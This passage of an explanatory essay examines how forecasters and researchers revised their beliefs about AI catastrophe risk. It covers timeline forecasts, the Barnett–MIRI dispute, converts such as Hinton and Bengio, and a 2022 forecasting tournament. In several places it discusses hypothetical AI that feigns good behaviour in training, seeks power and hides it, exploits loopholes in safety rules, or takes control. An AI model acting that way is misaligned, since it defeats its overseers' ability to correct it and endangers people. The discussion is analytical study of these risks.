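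He also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would rise from 25% to about 40%. His probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly, would rise from 30% to 50%. If AI failed to win gold, his estimate for transformative AI should have fallen to about 23.7%, because his original 25% had to equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely he thought each result was.

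An AI's mathematics medal bears on risk mainly through what it suggests about the speed of takeoff. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 40% chance after a hard takeoff and a 10% chance after a gradual one. If they raise their probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, their estimate of catastrophe rises from 19% to 25%. The medal is not evidence about whether the 40% and the 10% are right, which is what sceptics dispute. Christiano himself warned that the result wouldn't bear much on "deep facts about intelligence". The medal also looks like weaker evidence for a hard takeoff in hindsight, because AI had already reached the silver-medal standard in 2024.

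### Models that know what people value

Pinker argued that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a more careful argument, aimed at Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Barnett, who later co-wrote the essay on unfalsifiable stories of doom, distinguished two problems:

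1. Developers have to specify what people value, in a form they can inspect and use.
2. They have to get an AI to care about it.

He argued that MIRI had treated both as hard, and that GPT-4 had made the first look much easier, since it gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant. In an old essay by Yudkowsky, someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey told it to fill a cauldron, and called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Language models rarely misinterpret requests in this way.

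MIRI replied that the hard part had always been getting the AI to care about what people want. The record partly supports this. Barnett's own notes quote a 2017 MIRI research agenda, which warned that a system could work out its makers' goals without adopting them, just as people who learn why evolution made sex pleasant don't give up contraception. So MIRI had raised this problem before GPT-4 appeared. But Soares had also written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", which was a claim about the difficulty of learning what people want.

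Another reply is that MIRI used "human values" to mean something more demanding than ordinary moral judgement, closer to what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Barnett answered that the essay about the burning building concerned judgements any of us would make. Yudkowsky has also said that he uses "alignment" to mean something as basic as an AI that doesn't kill literally everyone.

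Bensinger and Soares each conceded a point. Bensinger said that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good at language so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI. Soares agreed that humanity won't be completely foreign to an AI trained on human text, though he didn't recall anyone having relied on the claim that it would be.

How far their estimates of the risk should fall depends on how likely they think developers are to solve the second problem. Suppose someone gave developers a 50% chance of solving the first problem and, independently, a 10% chance of solving the second. Alignment requires solving both, so the chance of failure was 95%. If GPT-4 leads them to raise the first figure to 95%, the chance of failure falls only to 90.5%. For someone who made the same change but gave the second problem a 50% chance, it falls from 75% to 52.5%. A pessimist about the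 second problem can therefore discover that they were badly wrong about the first and hardly change their overall estimate, much as a sceptic can accept that progress is rapid and still expect AI to be harmless.

A year later Barnett restated his point in a way that is harder to dismiss. He said his point was that models usually carry out what people intend, not that they understand people. This is also some evidence about the second problem, at least for today's models, but it is weak because Yudkowsky and Soares's point about friendly chatbots applies here too.

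The two problems are also easy to confuse. In September 2025, for example, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that nobody yet decides what values an AI has, because "we haven't figured out how to actually specify the values", which could describe either problem.

The clearest sign of motivated reasoning in this dispute is how people remembered their old views. One reviewer of Barnett's post thought that the whole community had changed its mind between about 2007 and 2023, but that many commenters had responded by attacking claims Barnett never made. Barnett accepted some of the blame because his wording had been careless. Yudkowsky added a note to the essay about wishes denying that it was a parable about AI, which the reviewer found implausible.

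### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has given critics much more to check. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an August interview, Kokotajlo's co-author Lifland said they wrote AI 2027 because they knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which each of them thought there was a 50% chance of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row below applies the shift of about a year and a half that they reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

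| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The oldest figures are rough, since the project inferred some of them from answers to other questions. Most of the later changes have stated reasons. In 2022 Lifland admitted he had "badly underestimated" progress on two well-known tests. In 2025 he moved his date later twice, first after corrections to the project's forecasting model and then because of early results from a new model.

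Both men moved their dates earlier in April 2026 because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. They now thought that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also changed his estimate of how capable AI must be before a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This risks counting the same model twice, since its results were also part of the trend in task length.

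Someone who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next revise a forecast, because if they could, they should revise it now. Kokotajlo's forecast dates have moved both ways since 2022, which is a good sign. Lifland's moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests each move was too small. He attributes one of these moves partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. That is a good reason if they knew things he didn't, but conformity would produce the same change.

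Newspapers exaggerated the January 2026 revision of the forecast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted an old date of 2027 for AI that codes autonomously with a new one in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project objected to similar articles because they compared the single most likely year in the old forecast with a median or near-median in the new one. Kokotajlo's median date for expert-level AI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

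By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast dates slightly earlier again and estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It admitted that its prediction of a Chinese national push in mid-2026 looked wrong. The group was less strict about its largest error, overestimating how much attention the public would pay to AI. The survey it had chosen showed no rise, but AI seemed to the group much more prominent than a year earlier, so it wondered whether it should have picked a better measure. Sceptics do much the same when they lose interest in a test that a machine has passed.

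They also clarified that their dates now assume AI develops as fast as technically possible. This assumption is reasonable for planning, but if governments or companies slow AI down, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right.

The project's updates don't include a history of its risk estimates, so readers can't use them to check whether the estimates changed along with the forecast dates. Kokotajlo's best-known estimate is a 70% probability of a very large catastrophe in which AI takes control. It is commonly misread as a probability of human extinction, a mistake he corrected in a July 2026 interview (Hamamoto, 2026). If the estimate stayed the same through the revisions, that wouldn't be suspicious by itself. Later dates give people more time to solve alignment, but his median moved only about a year later between the publication of *AI 2027* and April 2026.

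### The 2025 book and what would count against it

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest current case for expecting catastrophe. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that any superintelligence built with methods and understanding like today's would kill everyone. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, but they don't write its goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Once the AI has options it never had in training, they expect it to pursue something its makers didn't intend, much as people, whom evolution shaped to reproduce, invented contraception. They expect it to take the resources people need to live and to win any conflict. Engineers could test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and those methods would have to work the first time on a system that could.

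Quintin Pope had already criticized the comparison with evolution in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a 2023 reply to an interview with Yudkowsky. Evolution shaped how people learn, but it didn't train them on the modern world. People came to like ice cream by eating it. AI developers choose the training data and rewards themselves, so Pope thinks evolution is a poor guide to how training will turn out. His argument weakens the analogy, but it doesn't show that developers know which goals their choices produce.

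Barnett and colleagues dispute the idea of a single first try, since they expect a long period in which people can find and fix faults. The disagreement depends on how similar the last system people can safely test will be to the first one they can't. If they are very similar, the good behaviour of present models should substantially lower Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of the risk. People can get evidence about this before anyone builds a superintelligence by checking how well safety results from one generation of models predict the behaviour of the next.

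The thesis is also limited to AI built with roughly today's understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares would have much less reason to expect disaster if researchers could reliably read a system's goals from its internal workings and correct them, which nobody can do yet.

Yudkowsky has named some observations that would count against part of his view. In a comment on Christiano's post, he listed events he thought were more likely if Christiano was right. These included the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends (growth of about 19% a year), someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model, and fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. None of these has happened. They would be evidence for a more gradual transition, which would lower the risk by giving people more time to respond.

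Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but found it hard to design a bet that would pay out well before the end of the world. He and Yudkowsky had also looked for something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could take the larger risk of being wrong, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time. This difficulty supports the charge of unfalsifiability better than anything Andreessen said. Christiano thought that worldviews don't usually get falsified "so much as modestly undermined", which is a reason to make many small forecasts. The forecasts in this exchange covered mathematics, money and growth, but not the goals an AI would have.

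## Researchers who changed their minds about the risk

Most of the people described so far adjusted parts of their case but kept their conclusion, while some researchers have changed theirs. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter, who had all thought human-level AI was far away, said publicly that it might be close and that this alarmed them. Around the same time, a few people who study AI alignment looked at the same language models as these three and decided that alignment was easier than they had thought.

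### Hinton and digital learning

Hinton helped develop the methods that train neural networks. In 2015 he told Nick Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" (*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker, 2015). He thought political systems would use it to terrorize people. When the New Yorker reporter asked whether anyone could control an AI, he answered that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

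Geoffrey Hinton had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. In May 2023 he announced that he was leaving Google and said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023).

His new argument was about how machines share what they learn. A neural network stores its knowledge in weights, the numbers that set the strength of connections between its simulated neurons. In the abstract for a Cambridge lecture, Hinton explains that many copies of a network can study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so that every copy has what any of them learned (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). Brains can't do this because no two have the same wiring, so people have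 to teach each other slowly.

Engineers could copy a model's weights long before 2023, but this came to look important when language models became more capable. Hinton pointed out that the models held about a thousand times as much knowledge as a person in far fewer connections, which suggested that they might learn better than brains do.

This supports the first step of the argument for risk, that AI will become extremely powerful. For the second step, Hinton relies on his old doubts about control and on the familiar argument that gaining more control helps with almost any goal. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) argues that people probably couldn't stop a superintelligence that wanted to take control, so the most urgent question is how to ensure it never wants to. Hinton also suggested that digital minds should be less prone to war because they didn't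 evolve, which is close to Pinker's argument about natural selection.

The earlier date matters because it leaves less time to find a way to control AI. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### Bengio and an argument he already knew

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument, but he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and carried on with his research, "somehow looking the other way".

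When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures, as Pinker did with Mabel. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 then made clear progress at deliberate reasoning. Bengio had argued in his papers that neural networks were missing some ingredient for this, yet the progress had probably come mostly from more computing power and more or better data. He changed his estimate for human-level AI to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He had good reason to update, because his earlier forecast had relied on a theory about what current methods couldn't do, and GPT-4's progress went against that theory.

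Hinton's Cambridge lecture also influenced him. Bengio added that people transmit about 39 bits per second when they speak. At that rate, reading out a network with a trillion 16-bit weights would take about 13,000 years. The gap is enormous, although the comparison is a little unfair to people, who can convey an idea without listing the state of their neurons.

He returned to the old argument because of the new date. He read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable.

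Bengio also described why he had found this hard to accept. People want to see their work as good, and it is painful to think that it may contribute to something terribly destructive. He thought it was human nature to push such thoughts aside or find "comfort in reassuring arguments", and some days he wished he could do so himself. In another post, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he would really like someone to convince him that there was no need to worry.

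Bengio says he had the reaction that Turing called the "heads in the sand" objection, which is to reject an idea because it is painful. His account of himself is better evidence than a guess about an opponent's motives, but it can't show that the risk is large, since people would find the idea painful whether or not it was true. Bengio also said that biases were probably still affecting his thinking, and asked people on both sides to look for theirs.

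### His answers to the objections

A year later, Bengio addressed common objections, including some he used to accept, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He responded to the objection that AI only predicts the next word by arguing that the danger depends on what a system can do and what goals it has, however it works inside. He responded to the objection that human-level AI is decades away by arguing that laws and treaties can take decades too. He admitted that the chatbots of 2024 reasoned and planned worse than people.

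Bengio responds in most detail to the claim that companies will simply design AI that behaves well. Suppose developers give an AI a goal and a safety rule written in ordinary language. If the AI can easily achieve the goal while respecting every reading of the rule, there is no problem. If it can't, a system that searches hard for ways to achieve the goal will tend to find a reading that satisfies the rule's wording but defeats its purpose, much as a company's lawyers look for loopholes in a tax law. Legislators can close a loophole after someone uses it, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to do that with a superintelligence.

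This argument works only if the AI treats the rule as an obstacle. An AI that cared about the purpose of S wouldn't look for the loophole. The optimists' dispute is over whether training can produce such an AI.

Others hope that good AIs will defeat bad ones, since most AI owners mean well. Bengio answers that this depends on whether attack is easier than defence. An AI trying to kill people could release a pathogen without any risk of infection to itself, while the defenders would still need to find a cure.

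All these replies rest on a view about the burden of proof. Because the stakes are so high, Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. He rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs any probability, however tiny, because researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction-level harm. This is a sound argument for precautions if the risk is 5%, but it gives a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% no reason to raise that estimate. Readers can easily confuse the argument for precautions with an argument for the higher estimate.

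### Hofstadter and the fear of being eclipsed

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and self-reference. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview, Kim asked him what terrified him about AI. Hofstadter had learned about computers around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program, and assumed that anything like a human mind would take hundreds of years to emerge from such rigid machines. Then programs beat the best players at chess and Go, got better at translation, and answered hard questions in ordinary language. He said his "core beliefs" were collapsing.

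One surprise was specific to his theory. Hofstadter had explained the self as a kind of loop, but in a language model the signals that produce each word travel in one direction only. He hadn't expected depth from such a network. (The model does read its own earlier words as it continues, so the process as a whole has a loop in it.)

Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind over decades as AI became more capable. The forum post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* notes that he had energetically criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3 in public, but had privately expressed fears similar to his 2023 ones since at least 2014. His apparent reversal in 2023 was therefore partly a public admission of worries he already had.

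Hofstadter was mainly afraid that AI would become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He also thought it conceivable that AI would destroy humanity, but he didn't argue that it would want to kill anyone. The outcome he mainly feared might count as an existential catastrophe under Cappelen and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require extinction.

### Christiano in September 2026

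Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put it at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. They imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years if the first passes safely.

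Christiano gave two reasons. The first is that AI could fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and in the six months after that, the field might make more algorithmic progress than it has in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The second is that developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding at tasks, and this could motivate an agent to seek power and hide what it has done. Christiano thinks recent incidents suggest that this is more than a theoretical possibility. Unlike Hinton and Hofstadter in 2023, he cites new evidence about AI's goals as well as its progress.

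Readers of the statement disagreed about how much he had changed. One remembered him as an optimist who balanced out the people warning about the risk. Another doubted that he had played that role in public, and a third quoted an old post in which he was already unhappy about "a significant risk of trouble".

In 2022 he said that an AI gold medal at the mathematical olympiad would make him think a very fast takeoff more likely, so his greater concern about speed is a change he announced in advance.

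### Researchers who became less worried

The AI researcher Beren Millidge became less worried about the risk in the same months that Bengio became more worried. In a July 2023 post he described a "big update" over the previous half year. He had come to think that aligning agents like the language models of the time was "actually fairly straightforward" and that ordinary research had a good chance of doing it within ten years. Gyges quotes this post and several of his later ones in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, a 2026 collection of arguments against expecting doom.

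Millidge argues that because people talk about their values constantly, a model that learns to predict text learns those values largely without separate training. He also thinks it is easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about, just as most people can recognise a good meal that they couldn't cook. If so, a model's grasp of values should improve along with its abilities. He adds that developers can write synthetic training data to shape what a model learns, and can check it for deception before they release it.

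The dispute between Barnett and MIRI was about the difference between knowing what people value and caring about it. Control over training data is more relevant to caring, because it changes how a model behaves as well as what it knows. *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* is by a researcher who, in November 2023, gave this kind of control as the reason "why my P(DOOM) went down." Two months later, the same researcher published a post asking whether it would be easy to motivate human-level AI to be aligned but hard to do the same for superintelligence.

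Alex Turner's change was about arguments. He had earlier helped prove theorems suggesting that power is useful for most goals an ideal agent might have. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, rejects the "counting argument", which goes roughly like this:

1. An AI could behave well in training because it has good goals, or because it is pretending in order to pursue other goals later.
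2. Far more possible goals would lead it to pretend than to be sincere.
3. Training will therefore probably produce a pretender.

The third step follows only if training picks goals more or less at random. By the same reasoning, neural networks should be useless on new examples, because far more settings of their weights fit only the training data than work on new data too. Yet trained networks often work well on new examples. Gyges compares the argument to the creationist claim that evolution could never find a working protein among so many useless ones.

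Turner also argues that early writers on AI risk, including Bostrom, misunderstood reward. In modern training, reward is a signal that changes the model's weights, and the model needn't end up pursuing it. Similarly, a child whose teacher praises neat handwriting may learn to write neatly without coming to seek praise. This is compatible with Christiano's fear about goals that correlate with reward, but Christiano is much less confident than Turner that the result will be harmless. Millidge agreed with much of Turner's case but noted that some designs, such as programs that search through possible future moves, do maximise reward directly.

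Turner's criticism removes a reason to expect disaster, but it isn't evidence that AI will be safe. People whose risk estimates relied heavily on the counting argument should lower them, perhaps a lot, while those who worried mainly about careless companies or malicious users have little reason to change theirs.

Millidge's optimism has limits too. He thinks a good starting point won't be enough for an AI that keeps improving itself, and that developers will have to keep correcting it. Gyges is harsher on the other side, arguing that because its conclusions haven't changed, they aren't based on evidence. That doesn't follow, because a conclusion can rest partly on claims that the evidence didn't affect, as Pinker's did.

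### The same models, opposite conclusions

Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter were reacting mainly to what the models could do, and Millidge to how well developers could train them. Both kinds of evidence can be good at once. Suppose someone in 2021 gave superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years, and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did:

| Evidence they accept | Superintelligence within 20 years | Catastrophe if it arrives | Overall |
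|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Capability only | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Trainability only | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Both | 60% | 10% | 6% |

The figures are invented, but they show how two reasonable people could start with the same estimate and end up differing by a factor of 60 after each considers only half of the evidence. Someone who considered all of it would end up more worried than in 2021, but much less worried than someone who considered only capability.

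If developers can easily train a model to behave well, other people can easily retrain it to do harm. Bengio wrote in 2023 that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, could turn a harmless system into a malicious one at almost no cost. Millidge's evidence is therefore more reassuring about AI escaping its makers' control than about people misusing it.

### What a change of mind can prove

Researchers who read about GPT-4 and kept their old opinion rarely wrote essays about it, and newspapers had no reason to interview them. Gyges collected posts that Gyges agreed with. Nobody can tell from such cases whether researchers as a whole became more or less worried. Finding out requires repeated surveys.

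The cases also aren't independent. Bengio credits part of his argument to Hinton's lecture, and Hofstadter mentioned an interview in which Hinton said he partly regretted his life's work. Turner's post grew out of a memo inspired by a draft of someone else's essay on counting arguments. When three famous converts influence one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the view separately.

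People's accounts of why they changed their minds are unreliable. In a 2023 essay, Bengio attributed his change mostly to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and his reading. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he hadn't taken the safety arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. Both accounts may be true, but they give different weight to evidence and emotion. News reports can distort these accounts further. Bengio says he never made the statement behind a BBC headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

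Hinton made a similar point about writers in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a 2023 interview. He said that they don't know why a particular word comes to mind, but can make up a story afterwards with "some element of truth but definitely not the whole story". In the same interview, he called himself a "latecomer" to worrying about the risks, though in 2015 he had already doubted that people could control a more intelligent machine. The biggest change since then was in his forecast of when they would have to try to control one.

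## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a disagreement that events would settle in time. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with far more people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other sources, and could win prizes for persuading one another.

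The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had earned that title by forecasting events such as foreign elections, usually no more than two years ahead. The experts came from universities, research labs and think tanks and studied different dangers, so only about 30 gave forecasts as AI experts. Some accounts, including a forum post that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar, give the numbers as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the post's tables list 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions.

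### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

1. Participants made their first forecasts alone.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
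3. The organisers merged the two kinds of team, and everyone argued and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

Participants also had to explain their reasoning at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words in all. Everyone answered the main questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by Matt Clancy.

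The organisers needed a way to reward forecasts about 2100, which nobody can check for decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments work poorly for this subject, because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Waiting until 2100 wouldn't help much either. If one group gives extinction a 3% chance, another gives it 0.38%, and humanity survives, the result favours the second group by only about 1.03 to 1 (0.9962 ÷ 0.97).

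For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts, and the organisers scored only their predictions of others' forecasts. The idea is that if careful people tend to get closer to the truth, looking for the truth is a good way to predict their answers.

Forecasters can also predict their colleagues' answers well by knowing how those colleagues think. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. In both groups, people with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. Nobody knows whether reciprocal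 scores predict long-range accuracy, so the lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. The best-scoring fifth of the AI experts, a group of five people, put extinction at 0.24% rather than 3%.

To encourage persuasion, the organisers had teammates vote on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and paid the winners in cash.

### What the two groups predicted

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These are the final median estimates for AI:

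| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

An AI that took permanent control of the world without killing many people would count as neither, although it would be an existential catastrophe by most definitions. The threshold of 5,000 also matters. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in tribes with no outside contact. Another argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons. Someone persuaded by these arguments could expect AI to win a war against humanity and still give extinction a tiny probability.

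Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about some risks, but both groups put the chance of extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes at about 0.004%. They disagreed most about risks with no past record to base an estimate on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war. So part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is, which an argument about AI alone won't settle.

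Superforecasters cared about AI risk despite their low estimates. When asked where to put an extra $10,000 or 100 more researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they had to divide $50 billion from scratch, after the tournament.

It is hard to know how literally to take a figure like 0.38%. The organisers also surveyed members of the public, whose median for extinction by AI was 2%, between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. When the organisers asked the same people again and showed them a list of known small probabilities, such as the chance of dying from a lightning strike, the median fell to one in 30 million. Some respondents were apparently picking the lowest number on the list, because when the organisers removed the smallest examples, several people chose the new lowest one. Superforecasters are more used to small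 probabilities and should be harder to sway, but by 2024 nobody had run the test on them or on the experts.

### Months of argument, little agreement

Before any discussion, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI was 0.5%, and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end of the tournament, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and from a factor of 12 to 8. The superforecasters had moved away from the experts' estimate, so the gap narrowed only because the experts lowered theirs by more.

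Even this fall may not be the result of persuasion. Karger noted that the usual test of statistical significance treats the forecasts as independent, which they weren't, and that news about AI safety may have changed people's forecasts. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the two medians cover different people, some of the fall could be due to who dropped out. Karger concluded that there wasn't much convergence.

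*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) calls the participants' persistent disagreement the most puzzling scientific question to come out of the tournament. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that two perfect reasoners with the same prior can't knowingly keep different probabilities once those probabilities are common knowledge between them. The participants must therefore have started with different priors, doubted each other's reasoning, or reasoned imperfectly.

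There are signs of the first two. In one exchange, an expert cited the estimates in philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, found that many others saw recent progress in AI as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he was unprepared to argue the point. One person couldn't see how an AI would ever understand cause and effect, and McCluskey made headway with them by pointing to Judea Pearl's work on causality.

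McCluskey's account, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, also suggests that the debate was shallow. He didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. The organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions, but he would have preferred to spend the time on a few cruxes. Other participants complained in comments on the institute's announcement. One, whose team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and no longer having the question in mind when it came. Another said they had never seen a comment thread change anyone's view on something this complicated.

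The participants were also self-selected. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger thought that some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong. The true gap between experts and superforecasters could therefore be larger or smaller than the table shows.

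Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reconsidered his own estimate after seeing the result. He had put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%, far above either group's estimate. He usually allows himself to disagree with experts when they have bad incentives or don't understand probability, but he couldn't say either about the participants, so he lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%. He didn't lower it further because he had already heard and rejected the arguments McCluskey described. That is a fair reason to give a panel less weight, but it relies on one participant's view of a few teams, and a superforecaster could dismiss the experts for the same reason.

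Alexander also considered whether ChatGPT and GPT-4, released after the tournament, had made the forecasts obsolete. When the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, most kept their estimates.

### The forecasts that came due by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 questions had known answers, out of 172 by the institute's later count, which probably treats each date as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

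| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' figure for the olympiad is close to Christiano's 8% and about half of Yudkowsky's minimum of 16%. The result surprised the superforecasters much more than it surprised the experts, though it surprised both groups.

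Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI should now trust the experts more. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would treat the results as independent. They are related, because AI systems improved faster than most people expected at several similar things, so the fair ratio is probably much closer to that of a single result.

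Both groups also underestimated how much AI companies would spend. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $65 million. Alexander cited a leak that put the cost of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at $63 million.

On climate technology the errors went the other way:

- Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.
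- Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. These weren't necessarily the same experts, but the results are a reason not to conclude that people who know a technology well can generally judge how fast it will improve.

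Across all the resolved questions, the groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

Individual forecasters still failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to continue the existing trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

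### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

Participants' forecasting accuracy did not help settle whose estimates of extinction risk to believe. The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on events up to 2025 and compared the groups' estimates of existential risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

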